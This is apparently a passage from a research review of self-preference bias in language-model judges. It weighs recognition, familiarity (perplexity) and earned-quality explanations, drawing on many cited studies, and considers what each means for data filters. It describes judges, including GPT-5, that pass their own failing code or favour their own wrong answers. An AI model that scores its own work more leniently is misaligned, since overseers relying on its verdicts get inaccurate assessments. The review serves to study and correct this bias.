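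Some models picked their own answers more often than chance, and others much less often. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models consistently picked the answers of stronger ones. The pattern was broadly the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. They conclude that a model asked to find its own answer tends to pick the one it considers best. Accuracy did exceed 90% on a few questions, often because a model had refused to answer or used distinctive formatting.

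The results on news summaries follow the same pattern. Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of the two stronger models at all, and GPT-4, the strongest, did best at this. If the models were partly choosing the better summary when asked which one they wrote, recognition and preference would be correlated before any fine-tuning, because the two tests would measure nearly the same thing.

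Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When asked whether they had written a given text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones, although longer texts should offer more clues. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%. When asked to name the author from a list of all ten, the models were right about 10 to 11% of the time, roughly chance.

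On the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so its correct guesses about its own texts are not evidence that it recognised them. In their written reasoning, the models often linked high quality with the GPT and Claude families, which again suggests that they were judging quality when asked about authorship.

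These tests weaken the recognition view less than they seem to, for two reasons. First, Bai and colleagues counted answers, while the summary experiments measured probabilities, and a model that always answers "no" may still give "yes" a slightly higher probability when the text is its own. In the summary experiments, GPT-4 was also very unwilling to claim a single text as its own, but the probabilities showed some ability to distinguish its own texts from others. Second, a score could respond to a signal too weak to appear in a yes-or-no answer. But anyone who relies on such a signal to defend the view can no longer use the judge's own statements as evidence of recognition, and Pombal and colleagues base their reported split on those statements.

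### What a label does to a score

The second step of the view, that a judge raises the score once it knows the author, has better support. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the experiment by having ten models choose from a fixed list of 200 story elements, such as events and characters. Each model chose 20 elements, 30 times, and the models then judged the 300 selections on a seven-point scale. The elements were worded the same for every model, but a simple statistical classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

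Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, and some judges were more generous. When Chae and colleagues allowed for both, an advantage of 0.18 points remained. It shrank to 0.003 after they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection the same few scores. Removing judges after seeing their scores can be risky, but a second analysis, which kept all ten and let the size of the bias vary by judge, also found no significant self-preference.

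In the second experiment, each judge saw selections that it had rated about equally in the first, labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The labels were true half the time. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, and their true source had no significant effect. Most judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1.

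A judge that is told it wrote something tends to score it differently. The phrase "your own selection" tells the judge directly that the work is its own, whereas a model's name does so only if the judge knows that the name is its own. This may explain the apparent conflict with the medical study, in which naming the models slightly weakened the bias. Bai and colleagues found that models usually know which family they belong to but may not know their exact version. One model ruled out GPT-5 as an author because it believed that GPT-5 had not been released.

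### Preference without recognition

Together, these studies show that a judge can favour its own text without recognising it, because the same model weights produce both the text and the verdict. If a model has learned that a good medical answer lists every possible diagnosis, it will write such lists and also rank them highly, while judges that prefer brevity will rank them lower. This would produce the same self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured, and hiding the author would make no difference. GPT-5 probably has blind spots that work in a similar way when it checks its own code.

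The experiment with story elements is harder to explain by shared taste. A model that chooses the elements it considers most useful should also score them highly, but the bias disappeared in this experiment. Perhaps the four criteria in the rubric, such as coherence and originality, differed from what the models considered when choosing. Or perhaps much of the usual bias depends on written style, which this experiment removed.

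The fine-tuning result therefore supports a narrower claim than the researchers hoped. Summaries contain enough information to identify their author, since trained models did so with 90% accuracy, and training a model to use that information also changes which summaries it prefers. But the result does not show that an untrained judge uses the information when it scores a text. To show that, an experiment would have to make a text harder to recognise without changing its quality or style. Panickssery and colleagues suggest paraphrasing, but that changes the style too.

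### What the view predicts for a filter

If recognition is the cause, the risk comes mainly from using the same model as generator and judge. Filters that keep the best fraction of a pool are vulnerable when the judge's own texts compete with those of other models, as they did in the WizardMath project. If the judge wrote the whole pool, scoring all the texts higher by the same amount affects the filter only when it uses a fixed pass mark. The LiveCodeBench figures suggest how many more bad examples would then get through. GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and as judge it wrongly passed 128 of them. If it had missed its own failures as often as it missed other models' failures, it would have passed about six, although some of the difference is because its mistakes are harder to find.

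If judges favour their own writing because they recognise it, any other model could act as judge, even one from the same developer, because it would have no writing of its own to recognise. The sample configuration in *CuratorKIT*, where GPT-4o judges what GPT-4o mini wrote, would be safe. The medical study gives some reason to doubt this, since judges ranked the answers of their whole family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, about as much as they favoured their own. But that average includes each judge's own answers, so it cannot show how a judge treats answers from other models in its family. The recognition view also predicts that a judge will be fair to a pool that an unrelated model wrote, however predictable the judge finds the text.

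## The view that judges favour familiar text whoever wrote it

On the familiarity view, self-preference is one case of a general bias towards text to which the judge gives a high probability. A model writes by choosing tokens it rates as probable, so its own text usually has low perplexity when it acts as judge. It would also overrate anyone else's text with equally low perplexity. Most of the evidence for this view comes from texts that the judge did not write, where the recognition view predicts no bias.

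### Summaries by other systems

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, studied how GPT-4 rates news summaries from SummEval. This collection, published in 2021, contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 articles, with expert ratings for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. GPT-4 came out two years later, so it wrote none of the summaries.

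GPT-4's token probabilities were not available, so the researchers computed perplexity with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 generation. They grouped the summaries by rating and averaged the perplexity of each group, then did the same for the source articles. The table shows the averages for coherence.

| Coherence rating | Summaries, grouped by GPT-4's rating | Summaries, grouped by experts' rating | Articles, grouped by GPT-4's rating | Articles, grouped by experts' rating |
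|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7.03 | none | 7.21 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, so low perplexity is partly a sign of quality. But perplexity was 2.81 lower for the summaries GPT-4 rated 5 than for those it rated 2, while the same difference for the experts' ratings was only 0.44.

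The figures for the articles are harder to explain by summary quality. GPT-4 gave higher coherence ratings to summaries of more predictable articles, although a summariser has no control over an article's predictability and the experts' ratings were unrelated to it. The pattern was less regular for the other criteria. For consistency, the articles behind summaries that GPT-4 rated 4 were less predictable on average (perplexity 8.00) than those behind summaries it rated 1 (7.76), and only those behind summaries it rated 5 were clearly more predictable (7.44).

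Noise is unlikely to explain why the experts' ratings show a weaker trend. Random error does weaken the relation between a rating and other variables, but the human raters agreed with one another more than GPT-4 agreed with itself across repeated ratings. Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.659 among the human raters and 0.587 for GPT-4.

Stureborg and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate summaries without showing it the articles. Nobody can tell whether a summary has picked out the right content without seeing the article, yet the correlation between GPT-3.5's relevance ratings and the experts' fell only from 0.33 to 0.18 (Kendall's $\tau$). The judge must have relied partly on the summaries' wording, although this test does not show that predictability was the feature that mattered.

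### Measuring how far a judge overrates probable text

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the bias text by text. They scaled the judge's scores and the human scores to the same mean and range, then subtracted the human score from the judge's. A positive difference means that the judge was more generous than people were. Their measure is the rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) between this difference and the log-probability of the text:

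$$\text{BiasScore}=\rho\big(\log P(t_o\mid t_i,d),\ \text{Score}_m-\text{Score}_h\big)$$

Here $t_o$ is the text under evaluation, $t_i$ is the input it responds to and $d$ is the task description. $\text{Score}_m$ and $\text{Score}_h$ are the scores from the model and from people. The result is 0 if the judge's errors are unrelated to how probable the text is, and 1 if the judge overrates texts in exact order of their probability.

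The researchers used two tasks, turning structured data into English sentences (2,846 examples) and correcting grammar (4,221 examples). GPT-3.5 had a BiasScore of 0.38 on the data task and 0.43 on the grammar task, and Llama 2 13B had 0.17 and 0.21. In the data task, both judges were more biased on relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than on fluency (0.26 and 0.20). Fluent sentences tend to be probable, so some link between fluency and probability is legitimate. Relevance depends on the data, so the bias there is more likely to produce a wrong verdict.

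Two details of the method affect how to interpret these figures. BiasScore uses the probability of the whole text, not an average per token, so a long sentence counts as less probable than a short one. A judge that overrated short sentences would therefore also get a positive score. GPT-3.5's probabilities were not available, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's. This means that GPT-3.5's errors followed Llama 2's probabilities more closely than Llama 2's own errors did. The opposite would be more likely if familiarity were entirely specific to each judge, so GPT-3.5 may overrate text that is predictable to language models in general.

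### Whether authorship adds anything

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether familiarity can explain self-preference itself. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Their measure of self-preference is based on a standard of fairness for classifiers called equal opportunity. For pairs in which the judge wrote one of the answers,

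$$\text{Bias}=P(Y'=1\mid S=1,Y=1)-P(Y'=1\mid S=0,Y=1).$$

The two answers are numbered 0 and 1. $Y$ is the answer people preferred, $Y'$ the one the judge preferred, and $S$ the one the judge wrote. The formula is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the judge's answer, minus how often it agrees when they prefer the other model's answer.

GPT-4 had the highest bias of the eight judges. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (94.5%) where they preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs (42.5%) where they preferred the other one, a difference of 0.520. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two open models, also had a marked bias. The other five had a bias close to zero, and three of them slightly underrated their own answers.

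This measure overstates self-preference in a judge that writes good answers. Suppose a judge has no self-preference, its answers are better in 90% of pairs, and the judge and the human voters each pick the better answer 90% of the time, independently of each other. The judge would agree with people 89% of the time when they prefer its answer but only 50% of the time when they prefer the other, because half of the votes against its answer are mistakes. Its measured bias would be 0.39. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of its pairs, so much of its measured bias of 0.520 could arise this way.

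To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues computed each judge's own perplexity for both answers in a pair. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer in each group. Most of the six judges they could test chose the more predictable answer more often, and four did so more strongly than people did. They later found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which had written none of the answers.

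They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. If authorship mattered in itself, a judge would choose its own answer more often than another model's answer with the same advantage in perplexity. Four of the six judges chose both at about the same rate. This is the most direct evidence that familiarity explains self-preference, but only two of the six, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, had shown a marked bias. GPT-4, which had the largest bias, was left out because its perplexities were not available.

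Wataoka and colleagues suspect that an advanced model such as GPT-4 may also favour answers that follow its own policies when two answers are about equally good. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Answers that follow a model's policies might also have lower perplexity for that model, but nobody could check this for GPT-4.

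The familiarity view also fits an earlier result from Chae and colleagues, in which self-preference disappeared when models chose from a fixed list of story elements instead of writing freely. No model could use its own wording, so there was less reason for a judge's own selection to be more predictable to it than another model's.

### Predictability, quality and other causes

A judge that favours predictable text may simply favour good text, as the experts' ratings of summaries suggest. Creative writing is a useful test because its readers value some surprise. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 200 short stories on 11 dimensions, such as originality, surprise and value. People wrote half of the stories and five language models wrote the other half. The researchers also had a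 language model rate the stories, and used that model to compute their perplexity.

On all 11 dimensions, the judge's scores fell as a story's perplexity rose. The relation was moderate for originality and novelty and weak for surprise and creativity. The judge tended to give lower marks for novelty to the stories that were least predictable to it. People also tended to rate less predictable stories lower, but the correlations were weak, the strongest being −0.23 for effectiveness.

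However, the judge also scored model-written stories higher than human ones. Its average novelty score was 4.90 out of 5 for model-written stories and 4.20 for human ones, while people rated the two groups about equally, at 3.18 and 3.03. Model-written stories are probably also more predictable to a model, so the correlation with perplexity may partly come from some other feature shared by those stories.

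Separating predictability from such features requires a study that records several of them at once. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from judges of four open model families, none of which saw its own answers. The judges gave more support to answers from their own family than the other judges did. Those answers were also much more predictable to these judges, whose perplexity on the first 400 characters averaged about 2 for answers from their own family and about 4 for the others.

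With controls for quality, length and similarity of style, coming from the judge's own model family added 0.299 to an answer's log-odds of support. When Awuni and colleagues also controlled for how probable the judge found each answer, this fell by 61% to 0.116, which was still statistically significant. They call the reduction descriptive, not proof of a cause, because probability and family membership are correlated in the data, and a shared feature of style could produce both.

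In programming, familiarity seems to explain less. For each of nine open-weight judges, Pombal and colleagues sorted answers into four equal groups by how predictable the judge found them. Even in the most predictable group, judges passed code that had failed its tests 1.48 times as often when the code was their own. For medical conversations the ratio was only 1.03, close to the 1 we would expect if familiarity explained the whole bias. But a judge's own code may be among the most predictable answers even within that group, so the comparison does not fully control for predictability. The programming result could also come from the blind spots discussed earlier, where a model repeats its own misreading of a problem.

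None of these studies tested for cause by changing how predictable a text was while keeping its content and quality the same, so the topic of the text could be responsible. Wataoka and colleagues note that text with high perplexity often comes from areas that the model saw little of in training and may not fully understand. A judge might then wrongly give such text a low score because it cannot follow the argument, rather than because it favours familiar text.

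Disagreement with people is also not enough to show familiarity bias, as *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments on students' explanations of short Python programs, and OpenAI's o1 wrote 90. Three researchers and o1 then scored all 360 on a ten-point scale. o1 scored its own comments higher than the researchers did, and the assistants' comments lower. It also ranked the assistants differently. It rated two assistants about equally, although the researchers had given them averages of 9.63 and 7.03, and it preferred the one with 7.03 to another with 8.67.

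Recognition cannot explain the different order, because o1 wrote none of the assistants' comments. Chen and colleagues cite familiarity as a likely reason for the bias, but they did not measure perplexity. The researchers had also written the rubric and discussed their disagreements over three rounds of practice, whereas o1 received only the rubric's text. The researchers' overall scores agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of about 0.55 to 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement) and with o1's at 0.31 to 0.41. Comment length, though a crude sign of resemblance, even fits poorly with the idea that o1 rewards comments like its own. The assistant with 9.63 wrote about 65 words per comment, close to o1's 61, while the one with 7.03 wrote 22.

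### The same answer in another language

Translation comes closer to an experiment because it changes the wording but not the content. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each question and were told to ignore the language of the answers.

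When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. They were right more often when the correct answer was in English and the wrong one in another language than when the languages were swapped. Judges differed when the question was in the other language. Aya-Expanse-32B, a multilingual model, nearly always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual model built for judging, nearly always leaned towards the language of the question.

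Zhou and colleagues then tested whether low perplexity explains these preferences. A model can assign a low probability to a short answer from a test just because it would have phrased the answer differently. To avoid this, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style and computed the perplexity of only the words that carried the answer. The difference in log perplexity between the two answers correlated with the judge's preference at about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these figures suggests that perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

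They also fitted two regressions to predict the preference, one from perplexity alone and one from perplexity and language. Adding language improved the prediction a lot for less common languages such as Yoruba, but much less for Chinese. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

The researchers conclude that the language bias is more than a preference for low perplexity. That is probably right, but it is uncertain how much of the bias perplexity leaves unexplained. They acknowledge that differences in phrasing add noise to their perplexity figures. Noise makes perplexity look less important than it is, so some of the effect of familiarity can be wrongly attributed to language. Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages. Models often split words of less common languages into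 many short tokens, and the later pieces of a word are easier to predict, so the per-token average can make the text look more familiar than it is.

The judges may not have understood the answers in some languages. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B were close to guessing in Yoruba and Swahili. More generally, when both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in African ones. The gap was smaller in mathematics and engineering than in psychology, business and economics, where answers depend more on the language and its culture.

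### What a filter would lose

If the familiarity view is right, replacing the generator with an unrelated model as judge does not make a filter neutral, because the same texts may be predictable to the new judge too. The filter would discard too many good answers that are hard for the judge to predict. The size of this loss depends on $b$, the amount that familiarity adds to a score in the earlier scoring model. The assumptions are the same as before: the noise is 0.5, quality and familiarity are independent, and the filter keeps the top 20%. The loss is measured only among answers whose quality is one standard deviation above average.

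| Judge | Passes if one standard deviation more familiar than average | Passes if one standard deviation less familiar than average |
|---|---|---|
| Fair ($b=0$) | 55% | 55% |
| Weak bias ($b=0.1$) | 62% | 46% |
| Strong bias ($b=0.5$) | 83% | 14% |

The weak bias is probably closer to the available measurements. Awuni and colleagues found that an advantage of one standard deviation in probability raised a judge's support for an answer from 50% to about 54%, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.1 for a judge with the accuracy assumed here. The true value may be higher, because 55% of the verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. The researchers counted each reversed pair as a tie, which hides any preference between the answers. Weaker judges that favour predictable text more strongly, such as those in the Chatbot Arena study, could also have a higher $b$.

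Asking a judge for several marks gives limited protection against this bias. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 give marks for coherence and consistency in a single reply, and the two marks had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' marks. If unfamiliar wording lowers the first mark, it is likely to lower the others. A rule that rejects a text for any single low mark, like the one in *LegalOne*, would then treat one reaction to the wording as several independent faults.

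The evidence of a loss is strongest for less common languages. At least when the question was in English, judges were more likely to choose a wrong answer over a correct one if the wrong answer was in English and the correct one in another language than if the languages were swapped. A filter that compares answers in different languages would therefore tend to discard correct ones. A filter that scores each answer separately may do the same, since Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

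The studies of summaries and of sentences made from data show that judges rate improbable wording within one language lower than people do. They do not show how many correct answers a filter discards for this reason, since none of the researchers ran a filter and checked what it discarded. The results on stories suggest a similar risk for unfamiliar framings, such as a legal argument from an uncommon starting point, but a story has no correct answer, and the judge's low marks for novelty may not carry over to an argument. The case for dialects is an argument by analogy. A dialect shares most of its vocabulary with the standard language, so a judge may interpret an answer in dialect correctly and still assign its grammar and spelling a low probability. On the familiarity view, the judge would then mark the answer down.

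## The view that much of the measured preference is earned or is noise

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. Suppose one model solves 90% of a set of maths problems, another solves 50%, and their successes are independent. The stronger model alone is right on 45% of the problems, and the weaker one alone on 5%. If the stronger model judges the pairs with exactly one correct answer and makes no mistakes, it chooses its own answer nine times out of ten. A study that only counted its votes would report a strong self-preference, even though the judge chose the correct answer every time.

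Error can also look like bias. A judge that cannot tell which of two answers is better will often choose its own worse answer, but it would choose another model's worse answer just as often. The third explanation attributes much of the measured preference to such errors and to cases where the judge's own answer really is better. If this is right, the preference should shrink once researchers control for answer quality and the judge's general skill. It does shrink, though by how much depends on the method.

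### Subtracting a gold label

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, start from a model of scoring much like the one used earlier for filters. Judge $A$ gives an answer $r$ the score $Q(r)+b_A(r)$, its quality plus the judge's bias towards it. When $A$ compares its own answer with another model's, it chooses its own with probability $\sigma(\delta+b_A)$. Here $\delta$ is the difference in quality, $b_A$ is the bias towards its own answer, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose that answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the average gap between the two over all questions $x$:

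$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b_A)-\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Self-preference bias is measured here as the share of questions on which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share on which a gold panel picks that same answer. The panel was a majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and each saw every pair of answers in both orders. The questions came from AlpacaEval (everyday instructions), a German–English translation set and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), with 500 from each.

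One comparison on AlpacaEval shows why the subtraction matters. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B on 52.3% of the questions, while Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's on 50.0%. The gold panel chose Qwen's answers on 54.5%, so if anything Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it chose them more often than Llama did.

To check the panel, people compared the answers of two Llama models to 100 questions. People preferred the larger model's answer on 63% of the questions and the panel preferred it on 66%, but people and the panel agreed on only 74% of the questions, when random choices at the same rates would give about 54% agreement. With 100 questions, a win rate also has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, so this check is too imprecise to support DBG scores of two or three points. No panel of models can detect a preference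 that models share and people do not.

Small judges had by far the highest scores. When Qwen models of different sizes compared their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score was 41.7% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1% for the one with 14 billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should use larger models as judges. That may be good advice, but the scores do not show that small models are more partial to themselves. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time, so its DBG score is 50% minus the share of questions on which the panel preferred its answers. If that share were 8% for the smallest Qwen, choosing at random would give it a score of 42%.

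Conversely, the score can miss a bias when a judge's answers are much better than its opponent's. With a bias of $b_A=0.5$ and answers of equal quality, the probability that the judge chooses its own rises from 50% to 62%. If its answer is much better ($\delta=3$), the same bias raises the probability only from 95% to 97%. A DBG score near zero can therefore mean a fair judge or a one-sided match. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, won 92.4% of its pairs according to the panel and 93.0% according to itself, which left little room for a bias to appear.

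### Rewriting both answers in one style

Chen, Wang and colleagues also used the DBG score to test how much of the preference depends on style. They had DeepSeek-V3, which they left out of the gold panel for this test, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. In the attractive style, the score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2% and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3% to 1.4%. In the humorous style, the score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4% to 5.9% and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 2.0% to 1.2%.

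Both rival views predict such a fall, since rewriting makes an answer harder to recognise and removes the wording the judge would have chosen. But rewriting may also have brought the two answers closer in quality. As the panel's verdict on a weak model's answers approaches 50%, the score of a judge that guesses falls towards zero, which could explain part of the drop for the smaller models. To show that the content survived, the researchers plot numerical representations of the texts, which overlap before and after rewriting. Such a plot would probably not show a lost fact or a corrected mistake.

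Shared training data had a similar effect. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations, the two models scored 2.1% and 1.1%. The versions their developers had trained on different data scored 6.1% and 7.6%. Training on the same examples probably makes two models write alike and prefer similar text, so neither would favor its own output much.

### Warranted and harmful preference

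A panel is unnecessary when a task's answers can be checked. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each of eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges could declare a tie, and the researchers also recorded a tie when a judge contradicted itself after the order of the answers changed.

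Stronger models chose their own answers much more often. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer in 1.7% of comparisons and Qwen2.5-72B in 55.2%. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. This suggests that the strong models mostly chose their own answers because those answers were right.

To measure this, the researchers kept only the problems that exactly one of the two models had solved, and computed two rates against each of the seven opponents:

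$$\text{warranted share}=\frac{\text{own answer chosen and correct}}{\text{own answer chosen}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate}=\frac{\text{own answer chosen, other answer correct}}{\text{other answer correct}}$$

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a warranted share of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2%, averaged over the opponents. Both can be high because the warranted share is a fraction of the judge's votes for itself, while the harmful rate is a fraction of the problems that only the opponent solved. Suppose the judge solved 95 of 100 problems and the opponent solved only the other 5. If the judge chooses its own answer on 93 of the 95 and on 4 of the 5, then 96% of its votes for itself are warranted, but it also chooses its own answer on 80% of the problems it got wrong.

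Chen, Wei and colleagues warn that models become more confident in their own mistakes as they become more capable. The harmful rate did rise with skill on maths and general knowledge, and less clearly on programming. But strong models make few mistakes, so their rates can be based on very few problems. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against the five weaker opponents, but the published percentages imply only three or four such problems against Mistral 7B. Its harmful rate was 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. The average of 86.2% gives all seven opponents equal weight, so it depends heavily on the smallest samples.

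A judge can have a high harmful rate without preferring its own text. In the main experiment, judges gave their verdict in a single token, without working through the problem, so the blind spots discussed earlier could be enough to cause a high rate. When the judges reasoned first, the harmful rate on maths fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.3% to 21.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. We would expect such a fall if the votes came from hasty mistakes, but it would also occur if careful reasoning overrode a real preference.

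### One's own wrong answer and somebody else's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these possibilities by changing who wrote the wrong answer. They first split the usual measure of bias into two parts. Let Acc be the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is better than a reference model's. Let LSP be the average probability with which the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and ILSP the same probability when it is worse (the abbreviations stand for legitimate and illegitimate self-preference). The judge's total vote for itself, minus Acc, is then

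$$\text{Bias}=\underbrace{(1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP}}_{\text{unearned credit}}-\underbrace{\text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}.$$

Suppose the judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 questions, and the judge votes for its own answer with an average probability of 0.9 on those 60 and 0.4 on the rest. Its unearned credit is $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ and its unrecognised merit is $0.6\times0.1=0.06$, which leaves a bias of 0.10. The two parts can also cancel. With Acc at 0.75, LSP at 0.8 and ILSP at 0.6, both are 0.15 and the bias is zero, although on average the judge still gives most of its vote to its own answer when that answer is worse.

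Unearned credit is still not the same as self-preference, because a poor judge gives credit to anybody's bad answers. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to the reference, Roytburg and colleagues therefore looked for other models whose answers had also lost to it. They then compared the judge's two votes:

$$\text{excess}(x)=v_{\text{own}}(x)-v_{\text{other}}(x)$$

Here $v_{\text{own}}(x)$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer to question $x$ over the reference answer, and $v_{\text{other}}(x)$ is the probability that it votes for another model's losing answer over the same reference. In the example, if the judge votes for other models' losing answers with probability 0.35 on the 40 questions, its self-preference is the remaining 0.05.

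The researchers applied this test to 37,448 evaluation pairs from four earlier sets of experiments, including those of both Chen groups and the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 still showed a statistically significant preference. The table gives some of them, with the judge's vote for its own losing answers and how far this exceeds its vote for other models' losing answers.

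| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answers | Excess over others' losing answers | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 points | 873 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ | 25.8% | 10.3 points | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
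| GPT-4 | XSUM | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

On average, the judges' votes for other models' losing answers accounted for 89.6% of their votes for their own losing answers. That figure is a share of all the votes judges gave to their own worse answers, and when a judge guesses, all of those votes are errors. It therefore does not show that earlier studies overstated the bias tenfold. The excess in percentage points is more informative, and it is large for some judges.

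Roytburg and colleagues reused the AlpacaEval answers and gold labels that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released, so their results also settle the question about small judges. The smallest Qwen model split its vote almost exactly in half, whether the losing answer was its own or another model's, so its DBG score of 41.7% was almost certainly noise. The larger Qwen models had low DBG scores, 2.1% with 14 billion parameters and 2.6% with 32 billion, but their excess votes were 9.2 and 11.9 points. Controlling for noise reverses the ranking, and the more capable judges are more biased toward their own answers. Similarly, Qwen2.5-72B was among the judges that voted least for their own failing programs on MBPP+, yet it had the largest excess of the eleven judges.

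The results differ by task. On the maths problems, seven of the eleven judges had an excess of zero or less. On MMLU, seven of the eleven had a significant excess, which is odd for a test with one right option per question. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that judges may respond to how an answer is argued. A simpler explanation is that the judge and the other model had picked different wrong options, and the judge favoured the option it had picked. When the researchers included only models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar overall but less precise, which counts somewhat against the simpler explanation.

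On the news summaries, the test turned the self-preference of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 negative, by 18 to 23 points. Taken at face value, this undermines the data behind the recognition view. But the test compared GPT-4's summaries that lost to the reference with losing summaries from newer models, Llama-3.1-405B, Hermes-3-405B and DeepSeek-V3. Because a summary can lose by a little or by a lot, GPT-4 may have preferred the newer models' summaries because they were better. The gold labels for these summaries also came from a single model, GPT-5. The test does not address the fine-tuning experiment, in which training a model to recognise its own summaries made it prefer them more.

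Roytburg and colleagues offer a second argument that much of the measured preference is noise. They found that a judge's uncertainty about a question, measured by the entropy of its vote, was about the same whether the losing answer was its own or another model's. This is weak evidence because entropy is symmetric. A vote of 0.7 for an answer has the same entropy as a vote of 0.3, so a judge could strongly favour its own answers without changing the entropy.

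The effect of reasoning was also less clear under the new test than under the harmful rate. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict reduced the excess in some cases but tended to increase it for Qwen models and on MMLU.

### Answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which was being tested, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five dimensions. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

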